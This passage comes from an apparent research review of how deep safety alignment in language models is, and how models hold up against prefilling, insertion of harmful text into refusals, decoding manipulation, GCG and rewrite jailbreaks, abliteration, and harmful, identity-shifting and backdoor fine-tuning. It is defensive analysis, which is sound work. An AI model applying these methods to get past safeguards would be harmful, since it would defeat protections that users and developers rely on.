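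The worked example also leaves out the step that recovery training mainly changes, the move from a harmful answer into a refusal. Its nudges affect only the refusal state, so the chance of moving from an ordinary state into a refusal stays at 0.2 after training.

Kao and colleagues also ran a small experiment on real models, training Gemma 2B, Phi-2 and Qwen 2.5 1.5B on 100 harmful instructions. On HEx-PHI, Gemma's average safety score was 0.35 before training, 0.42 after ordinary refusal training and 0.46 after training in the style of Qi and colleagues. It reached 0.61 when they rotated the order of the phrases in each example, though they caution that this could make the model less useful. The gain from 0.42 to 0.46 suggests that recovery examples do less for a model without solid refusal training, but the judge was a model with only 1 billion parameters, so small differences in these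 scores mean little.

A model that starts to refuse doesn't always keep refusing. When Qi and colleagues forced base models to open with a refusal, the models still gave some harmful responses. Their aligned models never did, so the assumption that refusals are permanent seems reasonable for a chat model that writes the rest of its response undisturbed. But Lyu and colleagues later found that inserting harmful text partway through an aligned model's refusal can lead the model to stop refusing.

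## Does deeper alignment resist prefilling?

Recovery examples imitate prefilling, so if deeper alignment helps against any attack, it should help against this one. Qi and colleagues tested this on Llama-2-7B-Chat, using harmful answers to the 330 HEx-PHI instructions. They started the model's response with the first 5, 10, 20 or 40 tokens of each answer, let the model write the rest, and measured the attack success rate.

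| Prefilled tokens | Original model | After recovery training |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 42.1 | 2.8 |
| 10 | 51.5 | 2.9 |
| 20 | 56.1 | 3.4 |
| 40 | 57.0 | 4.5 |

Without a prefill, the original model gave no harmful responses to these instructions. A five-token prefill raised the rate of harmful responses to 42.1%, and the next 35 tokens added only 15 percentage points. We would expect this from a shallow divergence curve. After recovery training, the rate was 12 to 18 times lower at every prefill length.

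The test closely resembles the training data, though, since the model was trained on recovery examples with harmful openings of up to 100 tokens. It shows that the model can refuse after a short harmful opening, even for requests it hasn't seen. Longer openings, and harmful text elsewhere in the response, need separate tests.

### Longer harmful text, and harmful text further in

Lyu and colleagues ran both tests in June 2026. They fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat in three ways, using the safety data that Qi and colleagues published. They trained one model only on ordinary refusals, another to refuse after a harmful opening, and the third to refuse after a harmful passage placed inside a refusal. The table gives attack success rates on HEx-PHI, averaged over three runs, for 25 to 100 tokens of harmful text.

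| Where the harmful text is | What the model trained on | 25 | 50 | 75 | 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start of the response | Ordinary refusals | 75.3 | 80.4 | 81.6 | 84.3 |
| Start of the response | Harmful openings | 3.8 | 9.0 | 13.2 | 20.9 |
| Start of the response | Harmful insertions | 6.5 | 11.0 | 13.5 | 21.2 |
| Inside a refusal | Ordinary refusals | 76.6 | 80.4 | 83.6 | 85.8 |
| Inside a refusal | Harmful openings | 18.4 | 22.3 | 27.6 | 34.3 |
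| Inside a refusal | Harmful insertions | 2.7 | 3.4 | 4.8 | 5.9 |

The results for the model trained on harmful openings confirm Qi and colleagues' main finding. With 25 tokens prefilled, its attack success rate was 3.8%, compared with 75.3% for the model trained on ordinary refusals. Training on more ordinary refusals evidently does not deepen alignment.

The protection weakens as the opening gets longer, and at 100 tokens the attack succeeded about one time in five. The drop was more abrupt on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, where the attack success rate rose from 4.2% at 50 tokens to 20.6% at 75. Every harmful opening in this training was 50 tokens long, so the model lost much of its protection soon after the length it was trained on. Qi and colleagues varied the length of the openings up to 100 tokens, so this result doesn't show that the original recipe fails at that length. Lyu and colleagues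 chose a fixed length for simplicity and left varied lengths for later work.

The insertion test cuts a refusal off at a random token, adds the first tokens of a harmful answer and lets the model continue. The model trained on ordinary refusals complied about as often as it did after a harmful opening, so having begun to refuse gave it no protection. The model trained on harmful openings complied much more often when the harmful tokens came inside a refusal than when they came at the start. With 25 harmful tokens, the attack success rate was 18.4% inside a refusal and 3.8% at the start.

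This matters in practice because anyone who can prefill a response can also make it begin with a refusal. An attacker would have no reason to do this against a model with ordinary safety training, but it would be the better attack against a model trained on harmful openings.

### Is depth the right description?

Lyu and colleagues conclude from these results that depth does not fully describe what safety training should achieve. Whether they are right depends partly on how one defines depth.

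If alignment depth means how many harmful tokens a model can see and still recover, the insertion results count against it, because the success rates in the two tests were very different even though the number of harmful tokens was the same.

If depth means how far into a response the model can still switch to refusing, the results are easier to explain. Refusals can run to hundreds of tokens, so many of the insertions must have come after the 50 positions that the training covered, and the model may have failed simply for that reason. The experiment can't separate the effect of position from that of the preceding refusal. Breaking the results down by insertion point would help, since a model that fails even when the insertion comes within the first 25 tokens must be reacting to the context and not to the position.

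A model trained on harmful passages inserted after part of a refusal resisted harmful openings nearly as well as a model trained on such openings. For openings of 50 tokens or more, the gap between the two was within the variation between runs. On Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct the insertion-trained model matched or beat the other at those lengths, but on Gemma-2-9B-it it was about 5 to 7 points worse at every length. Training at many positions seems to transfer to the start of the response much better than training at the start transfers to later positions.

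After this training, harmful openings of 100 tokens still succeed 21.2% of the time. The insertions in training were also 50 tokens long, so training still needs to vary the length of the harmful text as well as its position.

Lyu and colleagues also suggest something to measure in place of depth. Take any partial response $\tau$, such as a refusal with a harmful passage added. Let $h$ be the next $n$ tokens of the harmful answer and $\mathcal{R}$ a small set of stock refusals. Their margin is

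$$\Phi(\tau) = \frac{1}{n}\log \pi(h \mid \tau) \;-\; \max_{r \in \mathcal{R}} \frac{1}{|r|}\log \pi(r \mid \tau)$$

The score is high when the model assigns the harmful continuation a higher per-token likelihood than any refusal in a set. It is used in training to choose the worst of 32 insertion points for each example, but it could also serve as a measurement. It needs no base model, and it separates a model that refuses from one that only rewords its answer, which per-token divergence can't do. But like suppression, it depends on the wording of the harmful text, and it would miss a refusal phrased unlike any in the set.

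On this view, the useful question is which partial responses a model can recover from. A divergence curve along fully harmful answers covers one kind, the prefixes of those answers. Qi and colleagues' recovery training covers the same kind, which is why the curve and the prefilling results agree so well.

### Prefilling against two other training methods

Kumar and colleagues' staged preference training provides another test of the curve because it suppresses harmful text deep into a response without using recovery examples. The method combines easy-to-hard sampling of the data with updates to the DPO reference model, and they also tested each part separately. For the prefilling test, they used 400 requests, began each response with the first 20 tokens of a known harmful answer, and had GPT-4o-mini judge the result. The rates below are percentages.

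| Training | Llama-3-8B | Qwen3-8B | Yi-1.5-9B | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (safeguards removed) | 88.2 | 88.8 | 82.0 | 86.3 |
| Ordinary DPO | 41.6 | 60.0 | 34.2 | 45.3 |
| Easy-to-hard sampling only | 35.4 | 44.6 | 19.6 | 33.2 |
| Reference updates only | 36.9 | 43.0 | 24.9 | 34.9 |
| Both | 29.1 | 23.5 | 15.3 | 22.6 |

The model with the deeper suppression curve resists prefilling better, and Kumar and colleagues offer the curve as the explanation. Each ingredient alone lowered the average by 10 to 12 points, and together they lowered it by about 23. Without suppression curves for the two intermediate methods, we can't tell whether depth increased in the same steps.

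Even with the full method, prefilling worked more than a fifth of the time on average. Some of those successes have little to do with depth, since the Llama model answered 13.4% of HEx-PHI requests harmfully even without a prefill. But the Yi model did so for only 0.8% of requests, so the prefill probably caused nearly all of its 15.3% rate under attack.

The judge read the 20 prefilled tokens along with the model's continuation, so it may have counted some responses as harmful even though the model went on to refuse. This would raise every rate in the table, so the ranking of the methods is more reliable than the rates.

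Gautam, Shah and colleagues (2026) reduced the measured effect of prefilling to zero in *Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack*. Consistency training teaches a model to behave the same way on two versions of an input, here a harmful request with and without a prefill. The original model predicts the first token of its response to the plain request, usually the start of a refusal. Training then pushes the model's next-token distribution towards that prediction at every position along the prefilled text.

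This is close to training on the quantity a divergence curve measures. If it works as intended, the model makes the same prediction at position 30 of a harmful opening as at position 1, while the base model predicts more of the harmful answer. The curve would then have no shallow region along such openings.

Gautam and colleagues report the result as a prefill attack rate, the compliance that the attack adds:

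$$\text{PAR} = P(\text{comply} \mid \text{request, prefill}) - P(\text{comply} \mid \text{request})$$

The PAR fell from 52% to 0% on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and from 36% to 0% on Gemma-3-27B-it. The test used 50 pairs of requests and prefills from a different dataset than the training data. With only 50 pairs, the true rate of harmful responses could be as high as about 6% even if no response had been harmful. A PAR of zero also means only that prefilling did not change how often the model complied, so a model that often complied without prefilling could score zero too.

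The same paper shows why some defences can't work against prefilling. Three other versions of consistency training teach the model to have the same internal states on the request with and without the attack. Each token's state depends only on that token and the ones before it, so a prefill, which comes after the request, doesn't change those states and leaves the training nothing to correct. Two of these versions left Llama's rate at 46% and 50%, and one raised Gemma's from 36% to 80%.

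Accuracy on MMLU barely changed with the successful version (from 59.4% to 58.6% on Llama). But MMLU doesn't measure whether the model will still continue harmless prefilled text. A model that has learned to ignore every prefill would be safe but less useful.

### Harmful openings of hundreds or thousands of tokens

*Any-Depth Alignment* (October 2025) tests much longer harmful openings. It measures refusal instead of harm, and counts a response as a refusal if a refusal phrase appears in the first 50 tokens after the opening. A model that steers away from the request without a stock phrase therefore counts as not refusing, so subtracting these refusal rates from 100% doesn't give attack success rates comparable to those above.

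After 25 prefilled tokens, refusal rates on AdvBench fell from about 100% to below 10% for most models with ordinary safety training, including OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss. Claude Sonnet 4, an Anthropic model released in May 2025, was more resistant but refused less than 25% of the time after 100 tokens.

The next table shows how often Gemma-2-9B-it refused, or a defence stopped the response, after 500 harmful tokens. The rates are in %.

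| Defence | AdvBench | HEx-PHI |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.4 | 1.3 |
| Recovery training | 58.1 | 47.0 |
| Asking the model whether its response so far is harmful | 99.2 | 95.0 |
| Llama Guard 4, a separate safety classifier | 94.6 | 93.0 |
| Reinserting the turn marker and letting the model write on | 90.8 | 79.2 |
| Reinserting the marker and reading the model's hidden states | 100.0 | 99.7 |

Recovery training covered openings of up to about 100 tokens, and the model still refused about half the time at five times that length. Refusal seems to decline gradually as openings get longer, so the paper's conclusion that such training merely moves the failure point deeper is a little harsh. But a 50% refusal rate is poor protection against anyone willing to try again. If attempts are independent, at least one in five tries will succeed about 97% of the time.

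*Any-Depth Alignment* suggests that the decline comes from a conflict in training. Ordinary instruction data rewards continuing the existing text smoothly, while recovery examples reward breaking off abruptly, and the habit of continuing is stronger once the opening is long enough. This explanation fits the results, but the paper does not test it separately.

The four defences at the bottom of the table check the response as the model writes it, without changing the model's weights. They do much better than training, but whoever controls the software that runs the model can switch them off. Training is therefore the more relevant defence for models with open weights.

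### Harm that the model registers but doesn't act on

Reinserting the turn marker is the most informative defence in the table. It involves no training, and the response stops if the model refuses within the next 20 tokens. With this defence, Gemma's refusal rate on AdvBench after 500 harmful tokens rose from almost zero to 90.8%, and Claude Sonnet 4's rose above 95%.

Safety training seems to have tied refusal to the position just after the marker. A divergence curve counts token positions from that marker, so inserting a new one returns the model to position 1, where divergence is high. The model could still refuse after 500 harmful tokens, but ordinary generation did not trigger a refusal.

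A model that refuses partway through a harmful answer might just be reacting to the request, which is still in the text, as it would at the start of any response. Its hidden states, the lists of numbers it computes at each token on the way to its prediction, suggest that the answer also plays a part. *Any-Depth Alignment* compared hidden states in harmful and harmless conversations. The two groups overlapped immediately after the request and became easier to tell apart as the responses went on, so the text of the response was adding information about harm.

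To measure this, the team trained a simple linear classifier on hidden states at the reinserted marker, sampled every 25 tokens through the first 500 tokens of each response. It classified over 99.5% of held-out examples correctly for several model families. The same kind of classifier did substantially worse on the last generated token. Similarly, a separate analysis of Gemma 2 found that internal features linked to refusal were nearly inactive throughout a harmful continuation and became active at the reinserted marker.

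The classifier's near-perfect scores should be discounted somewhat, because its harmful training examples came from a jailbroken GPT model and its harmless ones from other datasets. It could therefore have learned to recognise the GPT model's style as well as harm, and the prefilling tests used text from the same source as the harmful examples. But the classifier also caught harmful text that other models wrote themselves in response to jailbreak prompts, cutting the jailbreaks' success rate against Gemma from over 50% to 2%. It flagged only 0.4% of the harmless but alarming-sounding requests in XSTest, so it wasn't just reacting to dangerous words.

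The classifier separated harmful from harmless responses almost perfectly even in a DeepSeek model that often failed to refuse when the marker reappeared. In that model, information about harm was present but only weakly linked to refusal.

Chua, Wu and colleagues (2026) found something similar in *HARC* without inserting any tokens. They averaged a model's hidden states over the first 32 tokens of harmful responses and of harmless ones, and used the difference between the two averages as a direction that represents harm. In one type of jailbreak, which rewrites the request until it seems innocent, the hidden states showed little sign of harm at the end of the prompt, but looked like those of an ordinary harmful response once the model was writing its answer. The sign of harm was weaker in an attack that disguised the request as a coding task.

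Chua and colleagues' finding seems to conflict with the poor results for the last generated token in *Any-Depth Alignment*. But they averaged over 32 tokens, and averaging can reveal a signal too faint to read reliably at any one token. Their attacks worked through the prompt, so their finding supports the general point about recognition more than any claim about prefilling.

A shallow output distribution therefore need not mean that the model has failed to detect the harm. If the model still has an internal sign of harm late in a response, deeper alignment only needs to connect that sign to refusal, without first teaching the model to detect harm. This may partly explain why Qi and colleagues needed only 160 updates. Chua and colleagues trained this connection directly by making the internal directions for harm and refusal active together. On Llama-3.1-8B, the average success rate of four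 prompt-based jailbreaks fell from 43.0% to 9.2%, and the model refused harmless requests about as rarely as before.

### Released models in early 2026

The largest survey of prefilling suggests that these methods had not yet made much difference to open-weight models. In *Exposing the Systematic Vulnerability of Open-Weight Models to Prefill Attacks*, Struppek, Gleave and Pelrine (2026) tested 50 models from six developers in February 2026, including models in the Llama, Qwen, DeepSeek, GPT-OSS, Kimi and GLM families.

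The evaluation used 23 kinds of prefill, with five variants of each for every request, or 115 attempts per request. Most kinds were new. The main request set was ClearHarm, which has 179 unambiguously harmful requests that focus on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. It leaves out the milder policy violations that make HEx-PHI results harder to interpret.

Two judge models scored how helpful each response would be to someone trying to cause harm, on a scale from 0 to 1. Neither saw the prefill, so a harmful opening followed by a refusal couldn't raise the score on its own. An attempt $v$ with prefill type $a$ on request $r$ succeeded only if the lower of the two scores, $h(r,a,v)$, was at least 0.8. The study reports two rates over the set of requests $R$:

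$$\text{ASR}_{\text{any}} = \frac{1}{|R|}\sum_{r}\mathbf{1}\Big[\max_{a,v} h(r,a,v) \ge 0.8\Big], \qquad \text{ASR}_{\text{best}} = \max_a \frac{1}{|R|}\sum_{r}\mathbf{1}\Big[\max_{v} h(r,a,v) \ge 0.8\Big]$$

The first describes an attacker who tries every kind of prefill, and the second describes one who makes five attempts with only the best kind. Almost any attack would look strong with so many attempts, so Struppek and colleagues also sent each request 115 times without a prefill and scored the results the same way.

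The no-prefill control matters for some models. Without a prefill, DeepSeek-R1 gave at least one harmful response to 83% of the requests. Kimi-K2-Thinking and Qwen3-Next refused much more consistently, so the effect of prefilling on them is easier to see.

All 50 models were vulnerable to prefilling. Among six large recent models, the most effective single kind of prefill succeeded on 74% of requests for GLM-4.7 and on over 90% for most of the others. Using all 23 kinds brought the rate close to 100% for nearly every model. The main exception was Qwen3-Next Thinking, which reasons before it answers, but even its rate reached 75%. Larger models were generally no safer than smaller ones in the same family.

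How well the attacks worked depended heavily on the kind of prefill, and some prefills that worked on one model failed on another. The tests of depth described above mostly vary only the length of a harmful opening, so they probably understate what a determined attacker can do. A model that recovers from the first 40 tokens of a typical harmful answer may not recover from an equally long opening that makes compliance look legitimate. For this reason, Gautam and colleagues trained on prefills modelled on the 23 kinds.

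The survey is limited because most of its requests call for general information and little reasoning, the judges were automated, and nobody checked whether the harmful answers were correct. It also can't show why the models failed. Qi and colleagues had published their recovery training in 2024, and it requires few resources, but developers rarely say whether they use such data. Either most hadn't adopted it, or it didn't protect models against prefills this varied.

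Companies that host their own models can stop accepting prefills, as Anthropic has done with its newest ones. Developers of open-weight models don't have that choice, and their models are also open to other easy attacks. Struppek and colleagues compared prefilling with abliteration, which edits a model's weights to remove refusal. Abliterated versions of the three models they compared gave harmful responses to between 78% and 98% of the requests, about the same as the original models did under the full set of prefills. Even if training made a model completely resistant to prefilling, anyone with the weights could still use abliteration to similar effect.

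## Does deeper alignment resist changed decoding settings and optimised prompts?

An attacker who prefills a response writes the harmful opening. One who changes the decoding settings waits for the model to produce such an opening by chance, and one who optimises the prompt makes the opening more likely. All of them rely on the model to carry on from there. If $q$ is the probability that a response opens without refusing, and $h$ is the probability that a response with such an opening turns out harmful, then

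$$P(\text{harmful}) \approx q \times h$$

This leaves out responses that start with a refusal and turn harmful later, which are rare when nobody interferes with the text. Prefilling sets $q$ to 1. A shallowly aligned model has a very small $q$ but an $h$ close to its base model's. Recovery training should lower $h$.

### The worst of 49 responses

Qi and colleagues tested decoding manipulation using Huang and colleagues' method. For each request, they sampled one response at each of 49 settings (20 temperatures, 20 top-p values and 9 top-k values) and counted only the response that a scoring model picked as the most harmful.

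If the 49 responses are independent and each has a 1% chance of being harmful, the chance that at least one is harmful is about 39%. If each has a 0.1% chance, it is about 5%.

The 49 settings aren't equally risky, though. Suppose the first token of a refusal has probability 0.97 and a compliant token has the other 0.03. Every top-p value up to 0.95 then leaves only the refusal token, and a temperature of 0.5 cuts the chance of the compliant token to about 0.1%. Most of the risk comes from temperatures near 1 and from top-k, which keeps the second most probable token however unlikely it is. If the settings vary one at a time, the chance of at least one compliant opening across all 49 is about a third, compared with 78% if every setting had a 3% chance of one.

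*Toward Principled LLM Safety Testing* (2025) found the same contrast in Llama 3.1 8B, using a program that searches for a harmful response among those the model could produce under given settings. The search succeeded more than 90% of the time for every value of top-k, and clearly less often with top-p. A search can find responses that random sampling would almost never produce, so this result shows that harmful responses remain possible, but not how often the model would produce them.

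Ordinary safety tests can miss these paths. By default, Qi and colleagues sampled with a temperature of 0.9 and a top-p of 0.6, so when a refusal token holds more than 60% of the probability, the software never picks another token at that position. A model can therefore give no harmful responses in a standard test and still have a $q$ of several per cent.

### Before and after recovery training

Qi and colleagues ran the 49-setting test on Llama-2-7B-Chat and on the version with recovery training. They used HEx-PHI and MaliciousInstruct, a set of 100 requests from Huang and colleagues' paper. The last column below gives the per-response rate that would produce each result if every request and setting were equally risky.

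| Requests | Model | ASR (%) | Implied rate per response (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| HEx-PHI | Original | 54.9 | 1.6 |
| HEx-PHI | After recovery training | 11.3 | 0.24 |
| MaliciousInstruct | Original | 84.3 | 3.7 |
| MaliciousInstruct | After recovery training | 1.0 | 0.02 |

The implied rates are only rough estimates. The true average is higher than the implied rate if some requests are much riskier than others, and lower if some settings are.

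On HEx-PHI the implied rate fell about sevenfold, while prefilling success on the same requests fell by a factor of 12 to 18. If recovery training had lowered $h$ by that larger factor and left $q$ unchanged, the 49-setting ASR would have been about 4% to 6%. It was 11.3%, which suggests that the model recovers less reliably from openings it writes itself than from those written by a jailbroken GPT-3.5 Turbo.

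The fall on MaliciousInstruct is too large for $h$ alone to explain. An ASR of 1.0% reflects a single request, but even if the true figure were 5%, the implied rate would have fallen more than thirtyfold. Recovery training probably lowered $q$ as well, since half of its safety examples were ordinary refusals with no harmful opening. To separate the two effects, researchers could run the same test on the model that Lyu and colleagues gave extra training on ordinary refusals only, because it still complied after most harmful openings.

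*Backtracking Improves Generation Safety* (2024) offers some support for the claim that recovery helps against sampling. It trains a model to output a reset token that retracts what it has written so far, and then start again. On four sets of harmful requests, 6.1% of responses from a Gemma model trained this way were unsafe, compared with 10.6% from a version trained by DPO. The advantage remained when the researchers drew several responses at a temperature of 1 and kept the least safe.

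### Why more attacks still succeed on HEx-PHI

After recovery training, the attack still worked on about 37 of the 330 HEx-PHI requests but only one of the 100 MaliciousInstruct requests. The original model did worse on MaliciousInstruct than on HEx-PHI, so MaliciousInstruct isn't simply an easier test.

The most likely reason is that HEx-PHI includes milder requests. Half an answer about investing looks like any other text about investing, so it contains little that would prompt a model to switch to a refusal.

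Kumar and colleagues found a similar pattern after their staged preference training. With no attack, their models gave harmful responses to 2.6% of requests about illegal activity and 1.4% of those involving hate, harassment or violence. The rate was 15.0% for political campaigning, 18.7% for unqualified professional advice and 32.1% for requests that were not clearly harmful.

Sparse training data can't be the whole explanation. Malware requests made up only 2.1% of the training prompts and had a harmful response rate of 3.8%, whereas requests that were not clearly harmful made up 10.6% of them. These figures come from different models and a different test than Qi and colleagues' 11.3%, so a breakdown of that 11.3% by category would be better evidence.

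### Suffixes that aim at the opening

GCG searches for a suffix that maximises the probability of an affirmative opening, such as "Sure, here is". Qi and colleagues argue that this is enough for the attack to work because alignment is shallow. In the formula, the suffix raises $q$, so a model with a low $h$ should still resist.

Recovery training lowered GCG's success rate from 36.5% to 18.4% on HEx-PHI and from 65.6% to 19.0% on AdvBench. The search sometimes fails, so Qi and colleagues ran it ten times against each model and averaged the three most successful runs. This is reasonable for a security test, since an attacker would keep the best result, but a typical attack run would succeed less often. The average also doesn't show whether the search failed more often against the retrained model, which would be another form of protection.

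On HEx-PHI, GCG was a weaker attack than prefilling against the original model but much stronger against the retrained model, where it succeeded 18.4% of the time, compared with 2.8% for a five-token prefill. If the suffix only produced a compliant opening, the model should recover from that opening about as well as from a prefilled one. The suffix probably also interferes with recovery, since it stays in the model's context throughout the response. Qi and colleagues picked the best GCG runs, which makes GCG look stronger, but they also kept Llama 2's safety system prompt for GCG and left it out for prefilling, which should have made GCG weaker.

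They saw a smaller benefit against an attack that disguises the request as a programming task. Its success rate fell from 82.5% to 53.5%.

Lyu and colleagues report a much larger drop in GCG's success rate on Llama-2-7B-Chat, from 34.5% to 2.5% on 200 requests from another benchmark, HarmBench. They trained their model to refuse after harmful passages inserted into a refusal. They compared it only with the original chat model, not with one trained on harmful openings or on ordinary refusals, so the experiment can't show whether this training works better than recovery training. Safety examples also made up half the weight in their loss, compared with a fifth in Qi and colleagues'.

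Lyu and colleagues also tested three attacks that rewrite the whole request. Llama-2-7B-Chat already resisted these attacks, so there was little room for improvement. PAIR and TAP use a second language model to do the rewriting. PAIR's success rate fell from 7.5% to 1.0%, and TAP's fell from 5.5% to 1.0%. AutoDAN, which searches for a prompt that reads like ordinary text, had initially succeeded on only one request in 200.

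Recovery training made no measurable difference to how well Gemma-2-9B-it resisted AutoDAN. In *Any-Depth Alignment*'s test on 50 AdvBench requests, the attack succeeded 94% of the time against a version with recovery training and 92% against the original, a difference of one request. The same paper found that recovery training did make Llama 2 more robust to such attacks, though the model also refused more harmless requests.

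### Attacks optimised against the deepened model

A suffix that works on one model can fail on a retrained copy just because the weights have changed. This weakens Kumar and colleagues' GCG test, because they found their suffixes on the original chat models and reused them on every retrained version. They also ran three attacks optimised afresh against each model: PAIR; BEAST, which builds a suffix token by token; and a random search over suffixes. The table gives attack success rates in per cent. The averages for these three attacks follow from the overall means that Kumar and colleagues report for all five of their attacks, including prefilling.

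| Attack | Training | Llama-3-8B | Qwen3-8B | Yi-1.5-9B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reused GCG suffixes | Ordinary DPO | 23.6 | 31.6 | 16.4 |
| Reused GCG suffixes | Staged | 10.4 | 13.4 | 2.7 |
| Average of the three fresh attacks | Ordinary DPO | 34 | 49 | 34 |
| Average of the three fresh attacks | Staged | 25 | 40 | 9 |

Staged training more than halved the success of the reused suffixes on all three models. It did about as well against the fresh attacks on Yi, but cut their success by only about a quarter on Llama and a fifth on Qwen. The extra optimisation may not be the main reason for these smaller gains, because Kumar and colleagues found the largest gains under GCG and random search, and random search adapted to each model. The smallest gain was under PAIR on Llama, where the two training methods were within one standard deviation of each other. Together with the AutoDAN result on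 Gemma, this suggests that deeper training helps more against attacks that target the opening of the response than against those that rewrite the request. But the fresh attacks used only 40 requests, and random search ran only once per request, so a more persistent attacker would probably succeed more often.

BEAST and random search still optimise for an affirmative opening, the weakness that deeper training is supposed to address. An attack designed for a deepened model would target its ability to recover after such an opening. Lyu and colleagues' insertion attack does this, but it requires control over the response. No published test from 2025 or 2026 appears to do this through the prompt alone, and Qi and colleagues acknowledge that adaptive attacks may defeat their method.

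Tests that judge a single response per request also overestimate the model's safety. In *Sampling-aware Adversarial Attacks Against Large Language Models*, Beyer, Scholten and colleagues (2025) added repeated sampling to existing prompt attacks and raised their success rates by up to 37%. They also found that many common ways of optimising a prompt have little effect on how harmful the responses are. Qi and colleagues tested suffixes and sampling separately, so their results don't show how well the retrained model would resist both at once.

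### What the divergence curve says about these attacks

The late part of a divergence curve bears on $h$ but doesn't measure $q$, and the first point hardly measures $q$ either. Suppose the base model refuses at the first token with probability 0.05. An aligned model that refuses with probability 0.99 diverges from it by 2.91 nats, and one that refuses with probability 0.9999 by 2.99 nats, a difference that would be hard to see on a plot. Yet if every non-refusing opening led to harm, and each of 49 responses carried the same risk, the attack would succeed 39% of the time on the first model and 0.5% on the second.

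Summing the probability of all refusing openings would measure $q$ directly. A simpler alternative is to sample many responses at temperature 1, without top-k or top-p, and count the ones that don't refuse.

The curve is also limited as a guide to suffix attacks, because researchers compute it on plain requests and a suffix changes the input for every token of the answer. A model that diverges strongly from its base model late in its answer to a plain request may diverge much less when a suffix is added.

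A model can also resist sampling without deep alignment. Ma and colleagues' decide-first training is an example, since its effect on the divergence faded after the decision. When they drew 12 responses to each of 104 AdvBench requests under varied decoding settings, attacks succeeded on at most 9% of requests for any model, trained or not. They attribute the low rate to starting from a chat model, but Qi and colleagues also started from one, and their original model had an attack success rate of 54.9%. The number of tries also matters. The per-response rate that gives 9% in 12 tries would give about 32% in 49.

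After training, sampling almost never changed a decision to refuse into a decision to comply. Even if it had never happened in the 1,248 responses, the true rate could still be as high as about 0.24% per response, or an 11% chance of at least one change in 49 tries. That 11% is close to the rate Qi and colleagues measured on HEx-PHI after recovery training. When sampling does change the decision, the reply follows the new decision, so Ma and colleagues' training works mainly by lowering $q$.

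## Does deeper alignment survive fine-tuning?

Unlike prefilling, resampling and adversarial suffixes, fine-tuning changes a model's weights, so it can raise both $q$, the chance that a response opens without refusing, and $h$, the chance that such a response is harmful. Recovery training lowers $h$, but further training can raise it again.

### Six updates on harmful examples

Qi and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on 100 harmful requests with harmful answers, in batches of 64. At each token position they measured the loss on the training answers, the size of its gradient, and the divergence between the fine-tuned model and the original chat model. All three were largest at the first few positions.

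The attack success rate on HEx-PHI rose from 1.5% to 22.4% after two updates, 76.4% after four and 87.9% after six. It was 88.9% at the end of the full attack, after 25 passes through the data, so nearly all the increase came in the first six updates.

This divergence differs from the one that defines shallow alignment. The fine-tuned model comes first in the formula and the chat model second, and the text is the fine-tuned model's own answers to HEx-PHI requests. Because the fine-tuned model wrote the text, the per-token values do add up, at least approximately, to the total change in its responses.

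When the model gives a training token a lower probability, the loss is larger and so is the gradient on that token's logit. In the invented example used earlier to explain divergence, the aligned model gave the compliant token a probability of 0.01 at position 1 and 0.82 at position 20. A harmful training answer would then have a loss of 4.6 nats at position 1 and 0.2 at position 20, with gradients of magnitude 0.99 and 0.18. Safety training made the first token of a harmful answer very unlikely, so harmful fine-tuning pushes hardest on that token's logit.

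Qi and colleagues' prefilling results suggest that fine-tuning does somewhat more than change a model's initial tokens, though they conclude that changing those tokens is enough to undo its alignment. If fine-tuning had only made the model open every response compliantly, the attack success rate should have been close to the 57.0% reached by prefilling 40 harmful tokens, but it was 88.9%. Some of the difference may arise because the fine-tuned model writes its own openings, which it continues more readily than another model's text, but fine-tuning probably also changed what the model does after the opening.

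### Ordinary task data

Benign fine-tuning follows a similar course. Qi and colleagues trained the same chat model on Samsum, a set of chat conversations with summaries, and on SQL Create Context, which pairs questions in plain English with database queries. After ten updates, the attack success rate had reached 22.1% with Samsum and 13.6% with SQL. After the full training, which took more than 600 updates, it was 23.4% and 15.4%. Around nine tenths of the loss of safety therefore happened in the first ten updates. (The paper's appendix gives 25.5% and 14.9% for the end of training. Those numbers are identical to the untrained model's task scores in the main results, so they look like a copying slip, but they would lead to the same conclusion.)

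Gradients were again largest at the first tokens, for a reason unrelated to harm. Chat training makes a model assign high probability to opening its reply to an ordinary request with a phrase such as "Sure, I'd be happy to help!", but the responses in the task data begin directly with the summary or the query. Qi and colleagues suggest that correcting this mismatch takes large gradient steps, which also disturb the refusal prefixes at the same positions.

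The use of AdamW in these experiments complicates that account. AdamW divides each weight's update by a running estimate of how large its gradients have been, so a bigger gradient doesn't simply produce a bigger step. It seems more likely that the first tokens dominate the direction of the early updates, while the learning rate determines how far the weights move. If so, the learning rate during the first few updates should matter a great deal for safety.

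*Safety Offset Learning* (2026) offers another explanation, which is that benign data weaken safety when the model would have refused the request. The researchers took 100 ordinary Alpaca examples, rewrote each request in four ways that made a refusal progressively more likely, and kept the original harmless answer. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct refused 6%, 18%, 49% and 88% of the requests in the four sets. They then fine-tuned a fresh copy of the model on each set, and the sets with higher refusal rates did more damage to its safety on harmful requests. Fine-tuning on the original Alpaca examples did no damage, as the harmfulness score was 1.01 before training and 1.00 after.

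Training on such data teaches the model to comply where it would have refused, and this carries over to requests that really are harmful. This probably doesn't fully explain the damage from Samsum and SQL, since a chat model has little reason to refuse to summarise a conversation or write a query. The two explanations are compatible, and in both the damage occurs at the point where the model either refuses or complies.

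*When Safety Routing Breaks* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) studies the weights using the Fisher information, which measures how sharply a model's predictions change when its weights move. It finds that refusal depends on only a few directions in weight space, and that fine-tuning on 100 benign examples is enough to disrupt them, with most of the disruption in components close to the output. General ability fell only mildly. A few safety examples restored refusal, which suggests that the model still represented harm internally and had lost only the route from that representation to its output.

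### The recovery-trained model after fine-tuning

Qi and colleagues also fine-tuned the version of Llama-2-7B-Chat that they had trained on recovery examples. They used the harmful examples, the task data and two other attacks. Identity shifting trains the model on 100 examples in which it describes itself as an obedient agent and always answers affirmatively. The backdoor attack trains the model on 100 harmful requests paired with refusals and 100 that contain a trigger phrase and are paired with harmful answers, so the model looks safe until the phrase appears.

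The table gives the attack success rate on HEx-PHI as a percentage. The columns marked "warmup" come from runs in which the learning rate rose gradually over the first ten updates instead of starting at its full value.

| Fine-tuning data | Original model | Original, warmup | Recovery-trained | Recovery-trained, warmup |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 harmful examples | 88.9 | 89.4 | 55.2 | 51.5 |
| Identity shifting | 79.5 | 44.8 | 53.9 | 37.0 |
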